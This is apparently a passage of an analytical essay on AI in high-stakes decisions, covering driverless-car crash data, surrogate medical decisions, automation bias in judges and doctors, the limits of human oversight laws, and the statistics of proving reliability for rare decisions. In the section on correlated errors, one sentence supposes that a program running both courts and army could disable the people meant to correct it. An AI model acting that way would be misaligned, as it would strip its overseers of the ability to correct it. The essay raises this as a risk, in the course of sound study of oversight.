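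Waymo's employees wrote the peer-reviewed study too, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, is by three researchers who don't work for the company and were supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people don't report about half of their crashes, so the researchers read each report and counted only the crashes they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

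Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and Waymo still supplied the mileage data. The average also combines cities with very different results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

Critics object most to the comparison group, because the human figures include old cars without modern safety features. Some told the press that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. An earlier study, which Waymo also published, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational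 Design Domain Shift* (2026).

The human figures also include drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Including them is unfair if we want to compare Waymo with a good driver. But they are some of the most useful people in the sample for learning what personal stakes achieve, because a drunk driver has just as much to lose as a sober one and still drives.

So a machine can drive safely without facing any personal risk, and even serious personal risk doesn't stop some people from driving badly. That risk may still make human drivers safer, since people who felt no fear of crashing might drive far worse than they do now. Comparing them with Waymo's cars can't isolate its effect, because the cars also have better sensors, never get tired and avoided freeways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied.

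The companies that make driverless cars also have a lot at stake. Teoh and colleagues point out that a single notorious crash was enough to end Uber's driverless program, and another ended Cruise's. Such a crash can put thousands of employees out of work, which an ordinary driver's crash usually doesn't. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that a car doesn't need a personal stake to drive safely, but it can't show what would happen if the car's makers had no stake either.

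### Families who decide for patients

When a patient can't speak for himself, like the unconscious man in Ng's example, doctors usually turn to his family. Few people have more at stake than his wife, who will either lose him or look after him for years, and who will remember the decision for the rest of her life.

A relative who decides for a patient mainly has to work out what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler published a review that combined 16 studies of how well relatives do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses, and the people who would decide for them separately tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person for the role or had discussed treatment wishes with that person beforehand.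 Other research suggests that relatives often attribute their own wishes to the patient.

Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies in 2011 and found that at least a third of the people who made treatment decisions for others experienced stress, guilt or doubts about whether they had chosen correctly, often for months and sometimes for years. A smaller number found the experience rewarding, for example because they had been able to help.

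None of this shows that love makes people worse at predicting. The man's wife knows whether he dreaded hospitals because she has spent thirty years with him, and a stranger would have no idea. But her advantage comes from that knowledge, and having a lot to lose doesn't seem to make up for what she doesn't know.

If the aim is to predict a patient's wishes, a computer might do it better than relatives. Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate those wishes from the preferences of similar people. An early and very crude version, based on little more than what most people say they want, did about as well as relatives. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and perhaps his earlier medical decisions. They argue that such a system is technically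 feasible and ethically desirable, but they don't show that it predicts well. The patient's emails may include very little about ventilators, and he wrote them when he was healthy.

Advocates mostly present these predictors as aids for families. They might spare a wife some guilt, because she could tell herself she had followed her husband's wishes and not her own. They might also increase her guilt if she overruled the prediction. But a more accurate predictor would raise the same question as the sentencing program, because when she disagreed with it, she would usually be wrong.

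Patients' own wishes offer a good argument for letting families decide. In an American study published in 2000, most of the seriously ill or elderly patients surveyed said they would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. Perhaps they trusted their families to respond to circumstances nobody could foresee, or wanted to spare them from carrying out instructions the family hated. An accurate prediction of what these patients wanted would have to include their wish that their family and doctor decide.

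### When stakes corrupt

In the 1920s an Ohio village let its mayor try people for possessing alcohol. He was paid a fee for each trial only if he convicted the defendant, and he made $12 when he fined a man called Ed Tumey $100. The US Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 1927, ruling that the mayor's stake in the outcome disqualified him, because a judge must not have a direct financial interest in finding someone guilty.

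Modern recusal rules, which determine when a judge must step aside, apply the same principle more strictly. A federal judge in the United States must give up a case if she knows that she has a financial interest in one of the parties, however small. No one has to show that a judge with ten shares in a company ruled in its favour. The rule is based on the assumption that a financial stake is more likely to distort her judgment than to sharpen it, and that even if it didn't, the other side would have no reason to believe her.

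A decision-maker with no interests of its own would seem ideal from this point of view, and Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has made that argument for AI. In September 2025 he presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet responsible for public contracts. He said it would be impossible to bribe and that tenders would become entirely free of corruption. The appeal is easy to understand, because Albania has a long history of corrupt tenders and a human official can be swayed by money or by a brother in the construction business.

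It's true that a program can't be bribed, but the people who write it, choose what it reads and draft the specifications for bidders can be. At the launch, the government gave no details about human oversight or how it would prevent manipulation. In December 2025, the heads of the state agency that had developed Diella were placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicion doesn't establish their guilt, and the case didn't show that anyone had tampered with Diella. It does show how little Rama's argument proves, because if the suspicions are right, the bribes would have gone to the people behind the program instead.

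It is also unclear whether Diella ever held final authority. The presidential decree that created the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and making it work. That may be the right arrangement, but it puts a system that can't be bribed under the control of a politician who needs to win elections.

### Which stakes help with which decisions

Having a stake improves a decision most when the likely mistakes come from carelessness and when whatever hurts the people affected would also hurt the decision-maker. Both are true of a pilot. Having a stake did little to help the Nairobi students because most of their mistakes didn't come from carelessness. In Ohio it did harm because the mayor gained when the defendant lost.

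The evidence doesn't support the idea that exposure helps a judge choose between a four-year and a six-year sentence. There is some evidence that answerability helps, provided that she expects expert reviewers to read her reasons. Capacity to be changed has weaker support as a way to reduce errors, since one memorable case can teach the wrong lesson. In decisions about war, exposure seems to restrain people, which supports the worry about what rulers will do once their own citizens no longer have to fight. None of these studies tests role-reversibility, although the draft votes come closest, because a congressman who votes for conscription while his son is safe is imposing a burden that his own family won't share.

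Waymo's record fits the view that the people who build and run machines should bear the stakes, but it doesn't show whether liability or regulation would give them a large enough stake.

Some arguments for human judges don't depend on whether stakes lead to better decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would want a judge who could stand trial herself even if that didn't make her more accurate. Susienka thinks someone should bear the moral weight of the robber's sentence even when the sentence is right. Similarly, most people would still go to a friend's funeral if psychologists discovered that going did nothing for mourners' health, because they think they owe it to their friend.

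But people who argue this way can't also use the pilot and the fuel gauge as support. Much of the popular appeal of "skin in the game" comes from the belief that it produces better decisions. Without that belief, they have to accept that keeping a human judge may mean more wrong sentences. Making the decision can also harm the people who make it. A third or more of families who choose on behalf of a patient are left with guilt, stress or doubt.

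## Whether a human with the final say really decides

Suppose the judge keeps final authority over the robber's sentence and the program only advises her. It recommends six years. She reads the file, finds six years reasonable and signs. If she would have signed just as readily if it had recommended four years or eight, the program determined the sentence, even though only she could impose it.

Both sides of the dispute need the judge to do more than sign the program's recommendation. People who hold the irreplaceability claim want a human to judge the man, and a signature alone doesn't achieve this. People who hold the reliability view often count a human reviewer among their checks, but a reviewer can't serve as a check if she can't find mistakes. These needs differ, because a judge who throws the recommendation away unread decides the case herself but doesn't correct any of the program's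 errors.

PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026) describes a study in which 60% of US federal judges reported using at least one generative AI tool in their judicial work.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow bad advice when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools.

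Wrong suggestions from AI can sway experts too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Radiologists who used a tool with so many errors for months might learn to distrust it, but one that was wrong only once in 400 cases would give them little reason to stay alert.

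Training and the freedom to reject an AI's advice don't seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. In Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trial in Pakistan, doctors with training in AI could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six cases or ignore them. For one group, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The trial shows that many doctors missed mistakes they were free to reject, but it doesn't show whether doctors would do better without AI, because both groups had it.

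People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for sentencing, because a criminal sentence is much harder to check than a scan.

Checking is easier when the program shows where its answer came from. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students checked whether court filings met the requirements for ruling against someone who had never responded to a lawsuit. Students with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. But they were checking facts, such as whether a document was in the file, and a quotation can't settle a question of judgment, such as how long a prison sentence should be.

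The largest trial with judges is also fairly encouraging. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to get an AI assistant and training in how to use it, an assistant and only general training, or no assistant. Mehmood says that judges resolved more cases with no corresponding fall in quality, and Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports a 6.3% gain. But this doesn't show who was deciding, because a judge who copied good drafts without thinking would also resolve more cases with no loss of quality.

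### Rejecting right answers

Some judges have the opposite problem. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, a program scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, then recommended release or jail. Bail judges could overrule it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to jail someone.

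A judge might override the program because she wants to jail fewer people, which wouldn't be an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with what the program would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they relied on differences between judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

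The other 10% beat the program. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. The doctors who prescribed less warfarin after one patient's bleed reacted in a similar way.

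All of these judges had very little information. They usually decided from the program's report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Someone who thinks judges learn important things by meeting people could fairly object that these judges barely met the defendants.

For overrides to do harm, the program also has to be good. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a study of one judge's decisions with and without a different algorithm. The algorithm's advice didn't make the decisions more accurate, and on its own the algorithm did worse than humans.

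### A thousand cases

A reviewer can be good at spotting errors and still make the results worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, perhaps about bail, and gets 950 right. A reviewer who checks them all catches and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%, but also overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions, making 38 more decisions wrong. That leaves 942 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%.

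She isn't overriding at random, since she is 15 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. Her problem is that the system makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a small rate of needless overrides does a lot of damage. If *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she catches and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she overrides, she improves the results only if

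*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

In this example, she catches 15 errors but overrides 19 correct decisions, so her review adds more errors than it removes. It would do the opposite if she caught more than 76% of the errors or overrode fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

| System and reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, reviewer as above | 30 | 38 | 94.2% |
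| 95% accurate, she catches 80% of errors | 40 | 38 | 95.2% |
| 95% accurate, she overrides 2% of correct decisions | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |
| 80% accurate, original reviewer | 120 | 32 | 88.8% |
| 99% accurate, original reviewer | 6 | about 40 | 95.6% |

The last two rows show that the same reviewer improves a poor system a lot but makes an excellent one worse. An agency that tested its reviewers when it bought the system would therefore have to test them again after each upgrade.

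Reviewing fewer cases can also improve accuracy. Suppose the system marks 100 decisions as uncertain, and 30 of its 50 errors are among them. If the original reviewer checks only those 100, she corrects 18 errors and wrongly changes about three correct decisions, so accuracy rises to about 96.5%. But the other 900 people would get no human decision, and someone who holds the irreplaceability claim could hardly accept that.

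For yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy whenever more than half of them are right. The invented reviewer is right in only 30 of her 68 overrides. By contrast, radiologists in a study of more than 32,000 scans overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. That figure leaves out errors that the radiologists and the tool both made, but it shows that a human with the final say can be well worth having.

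Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. If each mistake the reviewer caught would have kept someone in jail for a year, and each one she introduced kept someone there for a day, most people would want her to stay despite the lower accuracy.

### Humans and AI together

Experiments on many kinds of task show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the human made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

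When the human was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one experiment, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

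The sentencing case is like the hotel reviews, because it assumes that the program is better than the judge.

Results with newer AI are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some details may be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial didn't show that a doctor with AI was better than AI alone.

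Most of these averages hide large differences between tasks. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. A court could try this by letting a program estimate the robber's risk of reoffending while the judge decides how much that risk should count.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Governments widely adopted human oversight before anyone had shown that it worked. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

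Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, like most of the bail judges. None of the documents defines meaningful oversight, and explaining the algorithm to reviewers can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. The underlying problem is that an agency buys a system because it outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

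Green also argues that the human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS scores might be wrong but allowed their use because judges could overrule them. It then upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing.

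The public may find a human reviewer reassuring too. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, who also ran the John Smith experiments, later asked 7,651 people about decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026) reports that human review closed at least part of the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions. But someone who hears that a human reviewed a recommendation can't tell how closely the reviewer looked. An agency that wants to seem fair therefore has a reason to hire reviewers even if they never catch a mistake.

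Green argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight will work, and the public should have to approve. He doesn't conclude that programs should decide alone. Some of his evidence is dated, since the law students did better with an assistant that showed its sources, and Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains. These newer results make it more reasonable to ask agencies to test whether oversight works. Such a test would be hard to run for sentencing, because there is no set of correct sentences to compare decisions with.

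### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and managers had for weeks ignored trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she thinks this account leaves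 out the people who gave them misleading instruments.

She sees the same danger in the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was partly to blame because she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

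The person officially responsible for a decision may be unable to fix the system behind it, like the airline desk agent in Vallor and Vierkant's example. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human decision-maker so that somebody will be answerable. A judge is at least partly protected by her immunity from lawsuits, but a nurse at a private hospital generally has no such immunity.

Fear of blame can also make a reviewer agree with the machine. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may shield judges from some of the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases a man who then shoots someone, she can point out that the program recommended it. Elections may push judges toward harsher decisions.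 In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), judges facing reelection followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants more often just before the vote, with little change in missed court dates or new arrests.

### What the law requires of the human

Some laws on human review require only that a human take part. Others require that the human be competent, and a few hold someone responsible for the result.

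Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply, such as when the person consents, but she can still ask for a human to intervene. Read literally, the article requires only that a human be involved, but guidance from European regulators adds that a "token gesture" isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Green notes that regulators also treat very frequent agreement as a sign that the machine is really deciding. This test seems too simple, because a perfect reviewer would agree with a 95% accurate system 95% of the time.

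The EU's highest court took a more promising approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan asked how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's final authority over the loan therefore doesn't matter if the score in effect settles whether the customer gets it. By the same reasoning, whether a judge really decides a sentence would depend on whether the judge would have signed whatever the software recommended.

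Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the competence of human overseers. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The overseer doesn't have to answer to the person affected, who can only ask the organisation for an explanation. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assist judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

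California's rules on health insurance also require competence. Since 2025, AI may not refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another professional competent in the relevant field may do so, after considering the patient's history. Insurers may still approve treatments automatically, which makes sense because few patients would complain. But a license doesn't guarantee attention. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was right, competent humans made these decisions without enough time to read most of the patients' histories.

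In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing people by AI alone. The word "alone" means only that a human must be involved, so how much it protects a worker depends on what the manager must do besides agree with the AI. A manager who has to investigate may discover that a worker's low productivity score came from a week in hospital.

The World Economic Forum reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. As Green says of similar rights, the affected person has to know about the right and request a review, often after the decision has harmed them. The World Economic Forum also reports that several Asian countries are moving towards personal liability for named officers. That makes a human answerable, at least to a regulator, but an officer who can't understand or withdraw the system would be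 a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

None of these rules secures the moral right to a human decision that Susienka defends, because a competent reviewer could follow all of them without caring what happened to anyone.

### Arbitration

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to use instead of a court. American courts can overturn their decisions only on narrow grounds, so an arbitrator's decision is often more final than a trial judge's.

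In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in April 2025, a man who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to throw out the award. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had handed the job to AI, and argued that he had agreed to arbitration by a human. The evidence was mostly circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article and had wanted to finish before a trip, and the award included facts that weren't in the record. LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written a passage, which proves very little, since chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI writing.

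The case shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell who decided, because an arbitrator who used AI to tidy his prose and one who let it choose the winner could issue identical awards. If the allegation is true, LaPaglia's argument from consent is good, because it doesn't depend on whether the award was correct. Similarly, a patient who hires a particular surgeon can complain if somebody else operates, even if the operation goes well.

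The American Arbitration Association avoids that complaint by telling people in advance that it uses AI. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The AI analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. This is close to Volokh's suggestion of trying AI judges first where both sides consent, except that the human keeps final authority.

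How much the arbitrator decides depends partly on money. The service is meant to be faster and cheaper than ordinary arbitration, and it can't be if she works through every document as though the draft didn't exist. Two companies disputing a roofing bill may accept a less thorough review, but a defendant facing six years in prison hasn't agreed to one, and the state shouldn't assume he would.

### When a final say is real

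*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including competence, information, and authority to override the system without harming one's career. The reviewer also needs time. If ProPublica was right, the Cigna doctors had the training and authority to approve claims, but nobody can judge one in 1.2 seconds. A court that uses a program to double its judges' caseloads may leave them little choice but to sign.

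The judge needs information that the program lacks, or she will only be second-guessing its assessment of the same file. The best bail judges seem to have had such information. In the sentencing case, the judge might learn at the hearing that the robber's wife has just fallen ill and nobody else can look after their children. She also needs to know which facts the program used. If it already took the children into account, she could count them twice.

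A competent judge knows when not to override the program. A court could give judges closed cases, some with deliberately bad recommendations, then tell them which bad recommendations they missed and which good ones they rejected. It could also record how overrides turned out, at least for bail, where later events show whether a prediction was right. Judges who always use the program when sentencing will gradually lose the skill they need to correct it, so they should decide some cases without it.

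Officials need more than an override button to be free to disagree with a machine. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override but nothing for agreement. This may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreement the easy choice for a tired official. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring written reasons for both, and having the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. If a judge writes down a four-year sentence and the machine then recommends six, she has to explain to herself why she would change her mind, and anyone who later reads the file can see whether she did.

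These conditions make it much more likely that she really decides, but they don't ensure that she decides well. They also cancel the program's time savings, because a judge who reads the whole file and reaches her own view first has done all the work the program was supposed to save. In the sentencing case, she will still sometimes replace a better sentence with a worse one. Someone who holds the irreplaceability claim can accept that for the sake of a human judgment. On the reliability view, she should be able to change the sentence only when she can point to something the program missed, such as the wife's illness.

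## Whether reliability can be shown for rare and irreversible decisions

On the reliability view, a system earns final authority by deciding well, so somebody has to be able to count its failures. This is feasible for prescription renewals, because American pharmacies fill billions of prescriptions a year, renewals are much alike, and a bad one often causes trouble soon enough for a doctor to notice and fix it. But a country may face a decision to launch a war or suspend its constitution only once in a generation, in circumstances that never recur, and a mistake can kill thousands of people or close the courts that would have ruled against it.

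### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of making *n* decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this happens when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If there are no failures in *n* independent, representative trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure.

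*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 10%. Utah's pilot requires 250 renewals before a group of drugs can move to its second stage. If all 250 are clean, they show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. One failure would raise that bound to about 1.9%.

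Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 renewals would take about 300,000 checked renewals with no failures. If doctors checked one renewal in ten, the system would have to issue 3 million to reach that number. That is a lot for Utah, but a national pharmacy chain could manage it.

The bound is a worst case, and people who treat it as an estimate can choose badly. A program that has made 100 decisions without a failure has a bound of 3%. A cautious hospital might therefore keep a doctor whose long record shows a 2% failure rate, although the program is probably better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that in such cases "it is better to be candid than conservative". The hospital should state what it already knew about the program, such as how earlier versions performed, and combine that with the trial results.

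This is good advice for prescriptions, where earlier versions exist. It helps much less with a decision that no system has ever made, because the estimate will depend mostly on the statistician's starting assumptions. Even two standard ways of assuming almost nothing give expected failure rates of about 0.4% and 0.2% after 250 trials without a failure.

### Why wars don't supply trials

Testers would need about 300,000 crises to show that a system would wrongly start a war less than once in 100,000 crises. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic count, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Even a perfect record across all 95 decisions would show only that a system's failure rate was below about 3%.

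It wouldn't really have shown that either, because the rule holds only if the trials represent the cases to come. A system that had mastered the crises of the nineteenth century would have learned little about nuclear missiles. The rule also holds only if nobody is choosing the cases to make the system fail. An enemy would study a military system and try to create the crisis it handles worst, whereas a patient with high blood pressure isn't trying to make the program fail.

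Someone must also be able to recognize a failure. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, at the start of the American Civil War. People still argue about whether he needed to, and nobody can rerun the war without the suspension. A sentencing program has a similar problem, but it decides thousands of comparable cases, and a panel of senior judges can review a sample.

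Engineers could test the system on 300,000 simulated crises instead of real ones. A perfect score would be useful, and a bad one would be a strong reason to stop. But the score would measure how the system performs in the crises its designers thought of, which might not include anything like Petrov's false alarm.

A defender of the reliability view might point to airliners. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody flies a plane that long before certifying it. Engineers test the parts separately and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a catastrophe. These calculations need care. If two parts have each passed 300 trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on each part's failure rate. Adding the bounds gives 2%, although a 95% bound on the total is closer to 1.6%. *Estimating Risk when Zero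 Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three compounds pessimism in this way.

The greater difficulty is that a judgment about war can't be tested part by part, as an aircraft can. Engineers know what a fuel pump does and how it wears out, so they can test it on its own, but nobody can separately test the part of a language model that produces its assessment of whether a foreign leader is bluffing.

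### A thousand errors at once

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. This often isn't true when one system decides many cases, because it can make the same mistake in many of them at once (correlated error).

If 1,000 judges decide one case each, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, they will make about 10 errors, give or take 3. If one program decides all 1,000 cases instead, and has a 1% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong, the average is still 10 errors, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000.

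Most arrangements fall somewhere between these two. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two deciders, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

| Correlation between deciders | Average errors in 1,000 cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 100 |

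Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. Human judges' decisions are surely somewhat correlated too, since judges attend similar law schools, follow the same precedents and read the same headlines when a released defendant kills someone. But two judges who share a prejudice will still disagree about many cases, whereas two copies of a faulty program may decide every case the same way.

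If every error sends one person to prison for two years and we care only about the total number of years, the program is no worse than the judges. Correlation matters when a thousand errors do more than a hundred times as much harm as ten. An appeal court that can hear 50 extra cases a year can correct ten wrong sentences, but a thousand would overwhelm it. Correlation matters most when the errors are irreversible and all happen before anyone notices. A shared fault is often easier to spot than scattered mistakes, and engineers can fix it everywhere at once, but this doesn't help people who have already been executed. The worst case is a fault in a program that runs both the courts and the army, because the program could disable the people who were supposed to correct it.

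Correlation between errors also makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose a system that renews prescriptions might receive a corrupted drug database and get every renewal wrong until someone noticed. A year without this fault counts as 365 trials, even if the system renewed millions of prescriptions, so it shows only that the daily risk is below about 0.8%.

Volokh proposes having several programs vote, which would help if their errors were independent. If three such programs were each wrong 1% of the time, the majority would be wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If all three had learned the same mistakes from the same data, the majority would still be wrong 1% of the time.

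### How reliable current systems are

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times human experts on each task and fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the time the humans needed. A system's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which its predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

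In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3 hours. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's earlier figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Both horizons have grown a great deal since then, but requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% still shortens the tasks a model can complete by a factor of about five.

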